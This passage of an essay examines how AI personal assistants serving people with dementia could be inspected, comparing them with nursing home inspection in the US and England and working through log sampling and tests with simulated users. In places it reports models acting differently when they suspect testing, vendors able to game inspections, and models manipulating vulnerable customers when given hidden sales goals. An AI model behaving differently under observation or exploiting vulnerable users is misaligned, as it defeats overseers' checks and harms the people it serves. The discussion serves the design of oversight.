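Who gets the alert also matters. Like many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed, a user might talk freely if alerts went to a friend she chose, but hardly at all if they went to her son.

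Some users do not mind being watched. In the South Australian pilot, residents were generally unconcerned by the false alerts, and the extra attention comforted some of them, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. Their reaction may reflect their loneliness more than their view of the cameras. They were also reacting to staff visits, which people tend to like more than the idea of someone reading their messages.

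A user with dementia may forget about the monitoring. She would then speak freely, which removes the objection that monitoring discourages her from doing so, but this should make everyone uncomfortable because the monitoring has become secret from her point of view. Reminding her every day would be honest but might frighten her each time. It seems better to tell her whenever she asks and when it matters most, such as just before an alert goes to her friend. The assistant could then tell her what it is about to send and let her add her own account.

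## Inspection in care homes and in home care

Cameras and alerts need somebody to set them up. Inspection can also protect people who have no one to do this, because outside inspectors visit regardless. Governments have inspected care homes for decades, and the United States publishes enough data about its nursing homes for researchers to test how well inspection works.

### A US nursing home inspection

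The health policy organisation KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) counts 14,700 American nursing homes with about 1.2 million residents. To receive payment from Medicare or Medicaid, a home must meet federal standards and accept inspections. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of both programmes, sets the standards, and state agencies inspect the homes. A state must inspect each home at least every 15 months, and the statewide average interval must not exceed 12 months.

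A care home gets no notice of an inspection. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) describes what usually happens. A team of up to five people, including at least one registered nurse, meets the managers and tours the building. The inspectors choose a sample of residents to interview in depth, talk to staff, watch them at work and follow up anything that looks wrong. They stay for 4.9 days on average, work from a manual of almost 900 pages, and can cite the home for more than 200 kinds of violation, called deficiencies.

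Interviews alone would miss much of what happens to residents with dementia. According to *Nursing Homes* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, inspectors also check whether the sampled residents' care meets their assessed needs, and look at outcomes such as pressure sores, weight loss and accidents. Weight loss, for example, can be a sign of missed meals even when a resident cannot remember whether anybody brought her lunch.

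Inspectors give each deficiency a letter from A to L based on its severity and its scope, which is how much of the home it affects.

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could cause only trivial harm | A | B | C |
| Could cause worse harm but has not | D | E | F |
| Has harmed a resident | G | H | I |
| Immediate jeopardy: serious injury or death has happened or is likely | J | K | L |

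KFF gives examples from inspections. One home got a D for answering call bells slowly. Another got a G because nobody had raised a bedside rail, and the resident fell out of bed and broke a thigh bone. A third got a J for failing to thicken the drinks of a cognitively impaired resident, who could have inhaled them. In the latest round of inspections, 93 per cent of deficiencies were in the row from D to F. About 5 per cent, or about 6,700, were G or worse, and 28 per cent of homes had at least one of these serious deficiencies.

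A home must submit a plan to correct each deficiency, and inspectors can return up to three times to check. If the home has not fixed everything within six months, it risks losing its Medicare and Medicaid contracts. CMS or the state can also fine it, stop paying for new residents or put it under closer scrutiny. The findings appear on Medicare's Care Compare website, where CMS (2026) planned to start showing fines for single incidents in June.

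States also inspect when somebody complains, usually a resident or a relative. They rank complaints by urgency, and the most urgent category now includes the discharge of a resident to an unsafe place, according to Consumer Voice's *Summary of SOM Chap 5 and 7 Updates* (2026). A quarter of the deficiencies that KFF analysed came from complaint visits. These visits can happen at any point in the inspection cycle, and inspectors arrive with some idea of where to look.

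Most homes get their routine visit on time. KFF found that 87 per cent had one in the 15 months to May 2026, but that about 3 per cent, or some 440 homes, had not had one since before January 2024.

### How much the state inspectors miss

CMS also has to check the states' work. Each year, the number of checks in each state must be at least five and at least 5 per cent of the number of homes the state inspects. In most checks, federal inspectors accompany and coach a state team. In a comparative inspection, which is more thorough, they themselves reinspect a home that the state has recently inspected. CMS's *Guidance for Federal Monitoring Surveys (FMS)* (2026) sets a 60-day limit for doing this. If they find a deficiency that the state did not cite, they decide whether the state's inspectors could have seen the evidence. The state can challenge their decision.

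GAO analysed 1,139 comparative inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2008. In about 14 per cent of them, federal inspectors found at least one serious deficiency (rated G or worse) that the state had missed. In about 70 per cent, they found at least one missed deficiency rated D to F. The share of inspections with a missed serious deficiency varied between 11 and 17.5 per cent from year to year, with no clear trend.

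The 14 per cent understates how often inspectors miss a serious deficiency, because many of the homes had none to miss. If 30 homes in 100 had one and inspectors missed it in 14, they failed in nearly half of the homes that had one. The true share could be higher or lower, since CMS did not choose the homes at random, and GAO warns against projecting its results to the whole country. The figures are also old, and newer national ones are hard to find.

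In 2008 GAO reported that state inspectors most often overlooked poor basic care, such as failures to feed residents properly or prevent pressure sores. Federal inspectors who accompanied the state teams saw that they had weak investigative skills and difficulty putting together the information they had collected. Some state inspectors may have seen both a resident's weight chart and the untouched lunch without connecting them. More records would not have helped these inspectors much, and the same will be true of many people who audit AI assistants.

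For 2026 CMS requires at least 695 checks. At least 180 of these, covering roughly one home in 80, must be comparative inspections. CMS reduced the requirement by about 10 per cent because a government shutdown in late 2025 kept federal inspectors from travelling. It also tells its staff to give priority to homes with poor records, complaints or media attention. This is a sensible way to find problems, but because of it nobody can use the results to estimate how much state inspectors miss in an ordinary home.

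Inspectors are not always independent either. Many states hire contractors to help with inspections, and CMS uses some of the same contractors for its comparative inspections. This creates a risk of conflicts of interest, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026). CMS could not readily tell which inspections the contractors had done, and said that overseeing the states' use of them was not its job. It has since agreed to record whether each inspector is an employee or a contractor.

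### Lighter inspections for highly rated homes

On 8 September 2026, states began giving some nursing homes a shorter, "risk-based" inspection. According to PALTmed's *CMS Launch Nursing Home Risk-Based Survey Nationwide September 8, 2026* (2026), it still covers every required area, but with fewer activities and a smaller sample of residents, and fewer inspectors complete it in about half the time. About 12 per cent of homes qualify at first. A home needs five stars overall on Care Compare, at least three stars for staffing, and an inspection score no worse than its state's median. It must also have had no recent citation for actual harm and no recent change of owner.

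The case for the shorter inspection is mostly about money. CMS (2026) says Congress has kept the inspection budget flat since 2015, so hours saved at good homes can go to complaints and to homes where residents are at greater risk. Every home still gets an inspection at least every 15 months, and a state can use the full version if it has concerns. Hall Render's *CMS Implements Nationwide Risk-Based Surveys for Higher-Performing Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2026) reports that CMS tested the method from 2023 in more than 100 homes in 22 states, and that CMS says it produced comparable findings.

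That result is less reassuring if the homes in the pilot were good. Two methods will agree almost everywhere when there are few problems to find, so their agreement is very weak evidence of how well they work in the rare bad home.

A smaller sample makes it easier to miss a problem that affects only a few residents. If staff are neglecting five of a home's 100 residents, inspectors who pick 20 residents at random have a 32 per cent chance of picking none of the five. If they pick ten, the chance rises to 58 per cent. Real inspectors do better than this because they look for warning signs when choosing residents, but they are still more likely to miss a problem if they choose fewer.

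The Long Term Care Community Coalition (LTCCC, 2026), which campaigns for residents, objects to the policy altogether. It argues that a home can decline quickly after a change of managers or a cut in staff, long before its rating falls, and that inspectors already miss so many violations that good ratings are inflated. CMS marks the qualifying homes with a gold trophy on Care Compare, which LTCCC thinks families should read as a warning that nobody has inspected the home vigorously.

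The criteria also depend partly on what homes report about themselves. Inspection results count for most in the five-star rating, but staffing and quality measures can raise or lower it. Some of the quality measures come from the same assessments in which homes, regardless of their star rating, left out many serious falls.

A home cannot qualify for a risk-based survey if it has failed an audit of its payroll data or its resident assessments, according to *CMS Announces Risk-Based Surveys Expanding Nationwide*, from AHCA/NCAL, the industry's main association. It also cannot qualify if two or more residents aged 65 or over have been diagnosed with schizophrenia since they moved in. The published figures on antipsychotic drugs leave out residents with schizophrenia, so a false diagnosis improves a home's figures. These are good rules, but the audit rule does not exclude homes that have never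 been audited.

A home that gets a lighter inspection has fewer chances to be cited, and a clean record qualifies it for the next lighter inspection. Audits of paperwork will not fix this circularity. The shorter visit still seems a defensible use of a flat budget, but it would be much easier to defend if CMS gave the full inspection to a random tenth of the qualifying homes, about 175, and published what the shorter one would have missed.

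### England's backlog

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England. *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals* (Eichler, 2026) reports that on 1 March 2026, 5,429 of England's 13,475 care homes, or 40 per cent, had gone five years without a full inspection. The share was 29 per cent in London and 87 per cent in Windsor and Maidenhead. Kevin Groombridge, who compiled the figures, has a professional interest in alternatives to the CQC, because he runs an organisation called Care Inspections UK and led the development of a new international standard for social care. In its reply, the CQC did not dispute the figures. It accepted that it needed to do more assessments and said that it monitors services continuously between inspections.

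Home care is much worse off. Townson (2026), chief executive of the Homecare Association, reports that 83.5 per cent of services that care for people in the community had no current rating in May 2026. Inspectors had never assessed 36.9 per cent of all these services, and another 46.6 per cent had ratings that were at least four years old. Over the previous year the CQC had rated about 78 of these services a month, but it needed to rate about 406 a month to keep ratings current.

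The Homecare Association, a trade body, says that councils are suspending some of its members from tenders because the CQC has never assessed them. It wants the government rather than providers to pay for clearing the backlog. But it used the CQC's own data, and its arithmetic is easy to check. England has 14,597 of these services, so rating each one every three years, the interval the association chose, would take 14,597 ÷ 36, or about 405 ratings a month. Rating them every five years would still take about 243 a month, far more than the 78 the CQC manages. At its current rate, the CQC would need more than 15 years to rate every service once.

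The rate has improved a little, to almost 96 a month in early 2026. The CQC has also become much stricter about who may open a home-care service. It granted about 174 of 3,053 applications in the six months to April. Checking new services carefully is worthwhile, but it does not show how existing services treat their clients.

The CQC published 5,401 assessments between April 2025 and mid-February 2026 across everything it regulates, including hospitals and GP practices, according to its *Quarterly update* (2026). That rate, about 514 a month, kept it on course for its target of 9,000 by the end of September. Assessing every home care service once every three years would take nearly four-fifths of that capacity.

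The CQC has responded with a lighter inspection. The Care Home Environment's *CQC to introduce ‘Return to Good’ assessments for care homes* describes a targeted assessment for services that the CQC has rated good on all five of its main questions and whose data show no significant risk. Inspectors concentrate on people's experiences and read only selected records. The assessment resembles the American one, but the difference in which services qualify should matter a great deal. American homes need a recent clean inspection, while English services must have a rating more than six years old. Even so, a short visit is better than leaving these services uninspected for another year.

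### Why private homes are harder to inspect

The difference between care homes and home care is partly due to the regulator's priorities. In the year to May 2026, the CQC published 2.2 times as many ratings of residential services as of community ones, although there are now almost equal numbers of each. But home care would be harder to inspect even if the CQC gave it equal attention.

An inspector in a care home can stand in the dining room at noon and watch a dozen residents eat and several staff help them. A home-care agency's clients may live in 60 houses and see a worker for half an hour at a time, so an inspector who wanted to watch would spend most of the day driving. Inspectors of home care therefore depend heavily on visits to the agency's office, phone calls to clients and the agency's records. The record of a visit is usually written by the worker being inspected.

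Home-care inspectors also find it harder to make surprise visits. A private home belongs to the client, who can refuse to let an inspector in. American law allows inspectors of Medicare's home health agencies to visit a sample of patients at home, but only if the patients consent. The CQC has often given home-care agencies a day or two of notice so that a manager would be in the office. Because an inspector has to arrange to watch a particular visit, the worker is likely to know about it beforehand, and few workers would treat a client roughly while an inspector is watching.

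The other difficulty is the lack of bystanders. In a care home, room-mates, other residents' visitors, cooks and night staff might notice something and complain. In a private house there may be only the worker and the client, and if the client has dementia, there may be nobody able and willing to report what happened. Townson warns that poor home care can go undetected for years. Among the community services that the CQC rated in the past year, 24 per cent got one of the two lowest ratings, twice the share since 2016. The CQC visits riskier services first, so this figure may not hold for unrated services, but it gives no reason to assume that they are fine.

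An assistant in a private home also works without bystanders. But unlike a care worker's words and actions, nearly everything it says and does passes through the vendor's computers, so an inspector with the power to demand logs can examine a conversation without visiting the home. Somebody still has to be in the room to see whether the user looks frightened when she says "yes please", because the logs won't show that.

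### Whether inspection improves care

For a long time there was little evidence that inspection helped the people in care. Cochrane's *Can third-party inspections of whether healthcare organisations are fulfilling mandatory standards*, a systematic review from 2016, looked for controlled studies and found two, both in hospitals.

In the South African study of 20 public hospitals, those in an inspection programme raised their average compliance with its standards from 48 to 78 per cent, while the others stayed at 43 per cent. But on eight indicators of the quality of care, the typical improvement was only 2.4 per cent. In the English study, inspectors checked hospitals' efforts to control MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Infections were already falling, and the inspections did not make them fall faster. Cochrane rated the certainty of this evidence as very low and concluded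 that the effect of inspection was unclear. Still, if the eight indicators measured quality well, the South African result shows how an organisation can get much better at meeting a standard without getting much better at its work.

Two recent studies of American nursing homes have much more data, because homes must submit daily payroll records and Medicare records patients' deaths. Gandhi and colleagues followed homes from one inspection to the next. They measured effort with an index based mostly on staffing, but also on measures such as how rarely a home used antipsychotic drugs. Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check on corrections. It then fell, and rose again as the next inspection approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. The mix of patients hardly changed, so healthier admissions are unlikely to explain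 the pattern.

Inspectors did not tell the homes when they were coming, but the homes could guess, because 74 per cent of inspections happened between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. For about the first 35 weeks after an inspection, a manager could be nearly certain that no routine inspection would happen.

Gandhi and colleagues modelled how homes respond to this risk and estimated that the present system saves 886 lives a year compared with having no inspections. In their model, inspecting 25 per cent more often would save 25 per cent more lives. Making the timing unpredictable, with the same number of inspections, would save 10 per cent more than the present system.

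Unpredictable inspections increase average effort because the first small risk of an inspection prompts a lot of effort, and further increases prompt less. As a toy example, suppose effort equals the square root of the weekly risk in per cent. If the risk is zero for half the year and 4 per cent for the other half, effort is 0 and then 2, so it averages 1. If the risk is 2 per cent all year, effort is always about 1.4, which is about 40 per cent higher for the same total risk. The actual curve gives a smaller improvement, and irregular visits also make regulators' information slightly less up to date.

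The figure of 886 lives is uncertain because it relies on a model applied to conditions far from those that produced its data. Nobody has observed American nursing homes without inspections in recent decades. Nearly all of the effect on survival came from patients in their first 90 days, many of them recovering from a hospital stay. Survival hardly changed among long-term residents, who are most like a user with dementia. They may have benefited in other ways, since the study also found that patients managed everyday activities such as eating somewhat better when effort was high.

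Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, studied the days around an inspection. Total staff hours rose by 5.9 per cent at the peak and returned to normal the day after the inspectors left. New admissions fell by 9 per cent. Homes also sent 4 per cent more patients to hospital and took them back within two weeks, which raises the number of staff per resident during the inspection. Part of the rise in staffing may be innocent, because somebody has to show five inspectors around and answer their questions, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason for the hospital transfers.

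Inspections can rank homes even when every home looks better than usual for the inspector. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived nearer to a home with an above-average inspection rating with those who lived nearer to a home with a below-average one, since distance affects where people go but should not affect how ill they are. Staying in a better-rated home reduced deaths within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. But the ratings predicted survival less well among homes that added more staff for the inspection, and they explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in homes' effects on mortality.

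Chen and Dillender examined citations for 14 kinds of problem. Some citations led to lasting improvements, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines did little.

There is only weak direct evidence that surprise visits find more than announced ones. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), Dutch inspectors visited nursing homes without warning and later returned by appointment. The surprise visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave the inspectors a better idea of the care that residents were actually getting. The announced visits were better for assessing how the home was organised. An Australian review of hospital accreditation, *Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods Literature review*, found too little research to say which kind works better.

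These results are compatible with the American ones, because the Dutch study examined what inspectors find on the day of a visit, while most of the benefit Gandhi and colleagues estimate comes from what homes do on days when an inspector might have come but didn't.

### Inspecting an assistant

An AI vendor has better ways to prepare for an inspection than a care home that brings in extra nurses. It could postpone a risky update, or give the inspector's account a more careful model than its customers get. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran its diesel engines more cleanly during them. A model may also behave differently during an inspection without anyone at the company intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested.

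Inspectors of assistants can therefore surprise a vendor by inspecting the past, which inspectors of care homes cannot do. In November, an inspector could pick an earlier week at random, say one in March, and demand its logs. The vendor could no longer change how it behaved that week, and daily fingerprints of the logs, deposited with an outsider, would expose any later edits. Inspectors would still need records from shops and banks to find missing entries. Nursing homes work hardest when the threat of inspection is equally strong in every week of the year, as it would be here.

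An inspector could also use a test account to pose as a customer with a failing memory and ask for the same kettle twice in a month. The account would need a plausible history and ordinary payment details, or the vendor's systems might detect the test.

Inspectors could sample an assistant's users as they sample a nursing home's residents. Residents share the home's staff, so inspectors can learn a good deal about the rest by checking what happens to 20 of them. Users of an assistant share its model, so a sample is informative about an even larger group. But a purely random sample would contain few users with dementia, and Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model could treat exactly these users differently. Inspectors of assistants should pick cases by outcomes that do not depend on the user's memory, as nursing home inspectors do when they look for weight loss and pressure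 sores. They could start with repeated purchases of the same thing, a run of returned goods, or a first payment to a stranger.

The grid of letters would need some changes for AI assistants. Ordering an unwanted kettle might be an A, and falsely reporting that a user's heart tablets had been ordered could be a J. Nearly nine in ten serious deficiencies in nursing homes are isolated, such as one aide leaving one bed rail down. A fault in a shared model, though, probably recurs wherever the same circumstances arise, so an apparent J (isolated) is really a K (a pattern) or an L (widespread). An inspector who finds a serious fault in one household should assume that it is widespread until the vendor shows that something peculiar to that household caused it.

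Chen and Dillender's finding about citations suggests that the standard should contain specific rules. Inspectors will apply a rule like "The assistant must act loyally" inconsistently, and vendors will contest it. A narrower rule would be "Before it orders a replacement, the assistant must tell the user about any guarantee it has found." Two inspectors with the same log would usually agree about whether the assistant had complied. Vendors can correct a fault overnight and reintroduce it with the next update, so inspectors should return after updates rather than on a fixed schedule.

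Complaints would probably matter more for assistants than the one in four figure suggests, because the person who notices a problem often knows something the logs don't record, such as what is already in the kitchen cupboard. But a user with dementia may never complain, and in a private home there may be nobody else to do so. A regulator should therefore accept complaints from anyone who sees the consequences, including pharmacists, bank clerks and neighbours. It can also learn more from each complaint than a nursing home inspector can. After a son reports the second kettle, for example, the regulator could have the vendor search every user's log for orders that ignored a valid guarantee.

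Speed would remain a problem. The CQC aims to pass the most serious safeguarding concerns to local teams within two working days, if nobody has done so already, and in January 2026 it did this in 90 per cent of cases. Two days would have been too slow for Linda Wongbandue, who had only until 8:45 that evening.

Inspectors of AI assistants' logs should be easier to check than nursing home inspectors, because two teams can examine the same logs. In a nursing home, a federal team that arrives several weeks after the state team finds different residents and staff, and has to guess what the state team could have seen. The regulator could also slip in some logs with known faults and count how many each team catches.

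Comparing two teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed, by the method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a set of logs and another finds 15, ten of which are among the first team's 20. The second team has found half of the faults that the first team found. If it has also found half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

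The estimate is accurate only if the two teams work independently. If neither thinks to look for flattery, their findings will agree closely and the estimate will be far too low. This is a good reason to hire the teams from different contractors and to choose the logs for re-inspection at random, rather than where trouble seems likely, as CMS does with homes.

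## Cost and detection at the scale of personal assistants

A nursing home inspector can check on many people in one visit. KFF counts 1.2 million residents in 14,700 homes, so an inspection covers about 82 residents on average. Users of a personal assistant mostly live one or two to a home, so a method that suits a single household may be unworkable for 10 million, depending on how much work each additional user creates.

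### What one more user costs

The 2026 figures for nursing home inspections in CMS's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committees* add up to about $601 million, or $500 a resident. This total combines CMS's inspection budget for nursing homes with separate Medicaid grants to the states, but excludes anything the states contribute themselves. CMS expected it to cover only 67 per cent of the year's routine inspections at most homes. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS budget proposal would shift nursing facility oversight* gives CMS's total inspection request for fiscal year 2026 as $442 million, or about $370 per nursing home resident. That is a poor estimate of the cost per resident because the request leaves out the Medicaid grants and also pays for inspections of hospitals, hospices and other providers, more than 67,000 facilities in all.

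Much of the work is answering complaints. In fiscal year 2024, states made 63,015 complaint visits to homes certified for both Medicare and Medicaid, six times the number of routine inspections. That is roughly one visit for every 19 residents.

Suppose 10 million households have an assistant that needs checking, each household is visited once a year, and one inspector can make 200 visits a year. The visits would require 50,000 inspectors. If each inspector works 1,800 hours a year, a visit takes nine hours, including travel and the report. A nursing home inspection takes at most about 2.4 hours per resident, even if five inspectors stay for the average of 4.9 days.

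Remote monitoring would save less on staff than it seems to, even though software does most of the reading. At the false-alert rate assumed earlier, a person who reviewed every alert would spend about six hours a year on each household. Ten million households would need about 33,000 reviewers, which is only a modest reduction from 50,000 inspectors.

Logs cost almost nothing to store, but a person would need more than 200 hours to read a year of a talkative user's logs, so people have time to read only a sample. A language model could read the whole year for about $4, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens (a token is a little less than a word).

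### Inspecting the shared model

Ten million people may use the same model. If 20 people spent three months examining one version of it, they would work about 9,000 hours, or three seconds per user. Examining that version would take no more work if it had more users.

The inspectors would have to repeat the work for each new version, because a good result for one is weak evidence about the next. In the experiments with hidden sales goals, OpenAI's newer models no longer targeted customers who were short of money. But when Jiang and colleagues gave the newest Gemini model a sales goal, its rate of exploitative replies rose by 21.6 percentage points more for these customers than for otherwise identical customers without money worries.

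Examining the model alone would also miss faults that come from how a household or business has set it up. The assistant might have stored a note in March that the kettle was broken and still be acting on it in November. A pharmacy's website, which the assistant uses as a tool, might confirm an order and later cancel it. A son might have raised the spending limit to £500 for one purchase and forgotten to lower it, or used the family settings to block messages from his sister.

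Hidden instructions can matter even more than household settings. The nine open-source models that Jiang and colleagues tested steered customers towards the chosen option in 13.9 per cent of replies when they had no sales goal. The rate rose to 54.1 per cent when the instructions explicitly set that goal, and to 69.3 per cent when they also offered the model points for succeeding. An inspector who tested the models without these instructions would have found only the lowest rate.

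Inspectors could test the model with different settings, but 20 on/off settings have more than a million combinations. Software testers often deal with this by testing every pair of settings in all four on/off states, which takes only eight well-chosen combinations of the 20 settings. This would catch a fault that appears when, say, shopping is on and purchase approval is off. It would not help with stored memories, which differ for every user.

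Complaints would also grow with the number of users. If assistant users prompted investigations as often as nursing home residents do, 10 million users would prompt about 525,000 investigations a year. Assuming each takes five hours, they would occupy nearly 1,500 investigators.

### Tests with simulated vulnerable users

It would be wrong to test a model on thousands of people with dementia when it might mislead them, so researchers often use simulated users instead. They either write messages that a vulnerable person might send or have another language model play that person.

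*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 500 messages that are riskier when an older person sends them. In one, the user asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. A reply passed only if it acknowledged the age-related danger and did not encourage it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 10.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 77.4 per cent.

These failure rates are probably too high. Many replies failed only one of the two criteria, and a healthy 68-year-old might reasonably resent getting a lecture about age with advice about a light bulb. The share of replies that failed both criteria still varied widely between models, from 3.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 28.2 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

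The models often failed to act on risks they could identify. When Fan and colleagues asked them directly, most identified at least 60 per cent of the messages as unsafe for older adults. A small program that pointed out the risk before the model replied raised DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate from 39.6 to 91.8 per cent. The best of the five existing safety filters tested caught only 38 per cent of the risky messages, so a family that relied on one for remote monitoring would miss most of them.

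Single messages cannot reveal harm that builds up during a conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 kinds of user with psychological vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania and depression. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A second model scored the chatbots' replies. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on and was worst with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. Simulated healthy users who made the same kinds of request got safer replies.

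The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the results do not measure how often real conversations go wrong. None of the 30 user profiles included dementia. The scoring is also uncertain, because the scores correlated at 0.49 with clinicians' ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), though clinicians agreed with one another even less, at 0.41.

Inspectors can also test a finished product without the vendor's help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes simulated users that talk to companion chatbots through the same public interfaces as real users. Such a test covers the vendor's hidden instructions and filters, which testing the model alone would miss.

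A few simulators come closer to dementia. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes one for everyday activities. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of AI agents in general practice, includes simulated patients who are disoriented or remember their medical history poorly. Two senior physicians checked 32 of its conversations and judged that the patients reliably kept to these roles. But simulated patients who stay in role may still not be typical of real patients, and even a large number of them may all be alike.

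### How closely simulated users match real ones

The best evidence on how closely simulated users match real people comes from customer service, where researchers can give both the same task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to real people, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7.

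Simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, showed little real uncertainty, and tried something else instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. This makes the agent's job easier. A woman who says "the kettle's gone funny" and then talks about her sister is harder to help than one who states the model number and her budget.

Simulators can also be wrong by different amounts for different people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the shopping agent's success rate varied from 67 to 76 per cent. They then tested some of the tasks with real people. The agent succeeded with only 39 per cent of American participants on tasks it had completed in 60 per cent of its simulated runs, and with 31 per cent on tasks it had always failed in simulation. Some of the gap between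 simulated and real users is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five runs each.

Among participants aged 55 or over, the agent succeeded 52 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 33 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The second group had only 22 people, but the gap is large. A simulator that ignored dialect could make an assistant appear to work equally well for both groups.

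Simulated patients are also too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real people who had filled in psychiatric questionnaires, including a clinical sample of adults aged 60 or over. Among respondents with the same total score, the models' answers varied less than real people's, by a factor of 1.5 to 11. The simulated patients tended to have nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real patients have some symptoms and not others.

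A simulated user with "moderate dementia" might similarly be slightly impaired at everything, while a real person with the condition might know the price of every item in the shop but have no idea that she went there yesterday. An assistant that does well with the simulated user could therefore do badly with the real one. Giving the simulator a real patient's pattern of symptoms restored between half and two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews. So inspectors could base simulated users on assessments of real people who consent.

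They could also hire actors. One of the datasets in *The Average Patient* came from healthy students told to fake the after-effects of an injury for money. The students denied particular symptoms 90% as often as genuine patients with the same total score, while the models did so at most 37% as often. If people are equally good at imitating dementia, which nobody seems to have tested, a few dozen actors with test accounts might find faults that thousands of simulated users miss.

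The remaining option is to test with real users in stages. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes an assistant eventually meant for older adults with mild cognitive impairment. It was first tested with people aged 65 to 80 whose everyday thinking was relatively well preserved, to find its faults before exposing more vulnerable people to them. The paper does not treat this sample as representative of people with impairment. Testing in this order is responsible, but no one will know how the assistant behaves with its intended users until it is tested with them.

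Simulated users are therefore good for finding faults and comparing versions of a model, but not for estimating how many real users a fault affects.

### How many logs to read

Logs come from real users, so inspectors can use them to estimate this. Suppose a fraction *p* of all conversations contain a certain fault. A log picked at random is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* logs picked independently are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore

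1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If half of all conversations contained the fault, inspectors who read three logs would have a chance of 1 − ⅛, or 87.5 per cent, of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a rare fault that occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, they need to read about 3/*p* logs.

Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, and 1 per cent of those users' conversations go wrong. Suppose also that vulnerable users have as many conversations as other users, whose conversations never go wrong in this way. Then *p* is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002, and inspectors need a random sample of about 15,000 logs. If they sample only from vulnerable users, *p* is 0.01 and they need about 300. At ten minutes a log, that reduces the work from 2,500 hours to 50.

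The formula does not include the total number of users, so the same sample size works for 10 million users or 100 million. With 10 million users, even the larger sample takes less than a second of work per user. But finding no faults is only modestly reassuring, because one time in 20, a sample of 15,000 would miss a fault that occurs in 0.02 per cent of conversations. If each of the 10 million users has one conversation a day, that fault would affect 2,000 conversations a day.

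The logs should come from different users, because faults may be concentrated among a few of them. For example, 1 per cent of vulnerable users' conversations might go wrong because 2 per cent of these users have an assistant that misleads them half the time. One log from each of 300 vulnerable users would still give a 95 per cent chance of finding a misleading conversation. Ten logs from each of 30 users would give only a 45 per cent chance, because the 30 would probably include no affected user.

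### When reviewers make mistakes

These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *s* of them, the sample has to be 1/*s* times as large. Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed up to 30 per cent of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, and missed fewer when the customer was not vulnerable. This may be because a kind reply and a manipulative one can both mention the customer's troubles. If the reviewer misses 30 per cent of faults, the random sample grows to about 21,400 logs and the sample of vulnerable users to about 430.

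False alerts are a bigger problem for the random sample. Each sample contains about three real cases, but a reviewer who wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless logs would raise about 150 false alerts in the random sample and only about three in the other sample.

Inspectors who want to know how common a fault is can correct for both kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978. If *f* is the share of harmless logs that the reviewer wrongly flags, then

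true share of faulty logs = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a reviewer catches 70 per cent of faults, wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless logs, and flags 1.69 per cent of the logs from vulnerable users. The true share of those users' logs that contain a fault is then (0.0169 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or 1 per cent. Without this correction, the fault would look 69 per cent more common than it is.

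The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alert rate when faults are very rare. In the random sample, where only 0.02 per cent of logs are faulty, an inspector who believed the false-alert rate was 1 per cent when it was 1.1 per cent would estimate the share of faulty logs at about 0.16 per cent, eight times the true share. People would have to check many logs by hand to measure the reviewer's error rates precisely enough to avoid such mistakes.

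As with CMS's choice of homes to reinspect, picking logs that look suspicious turns up more faults but cannot show how common they are. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand people from long real conversations, looked for messages that a system could answer well only by remembering something earlier. A random sample of 1,169 usable messages contained 40 of these, and a search of 11,581 others found 364 more. The paper calculates rates only from the random sample. An inspector likewise needs a random sample of vulnerable users' logs to estimate how common faults are, and can also search for suspicious logs to learn what the faults look like.

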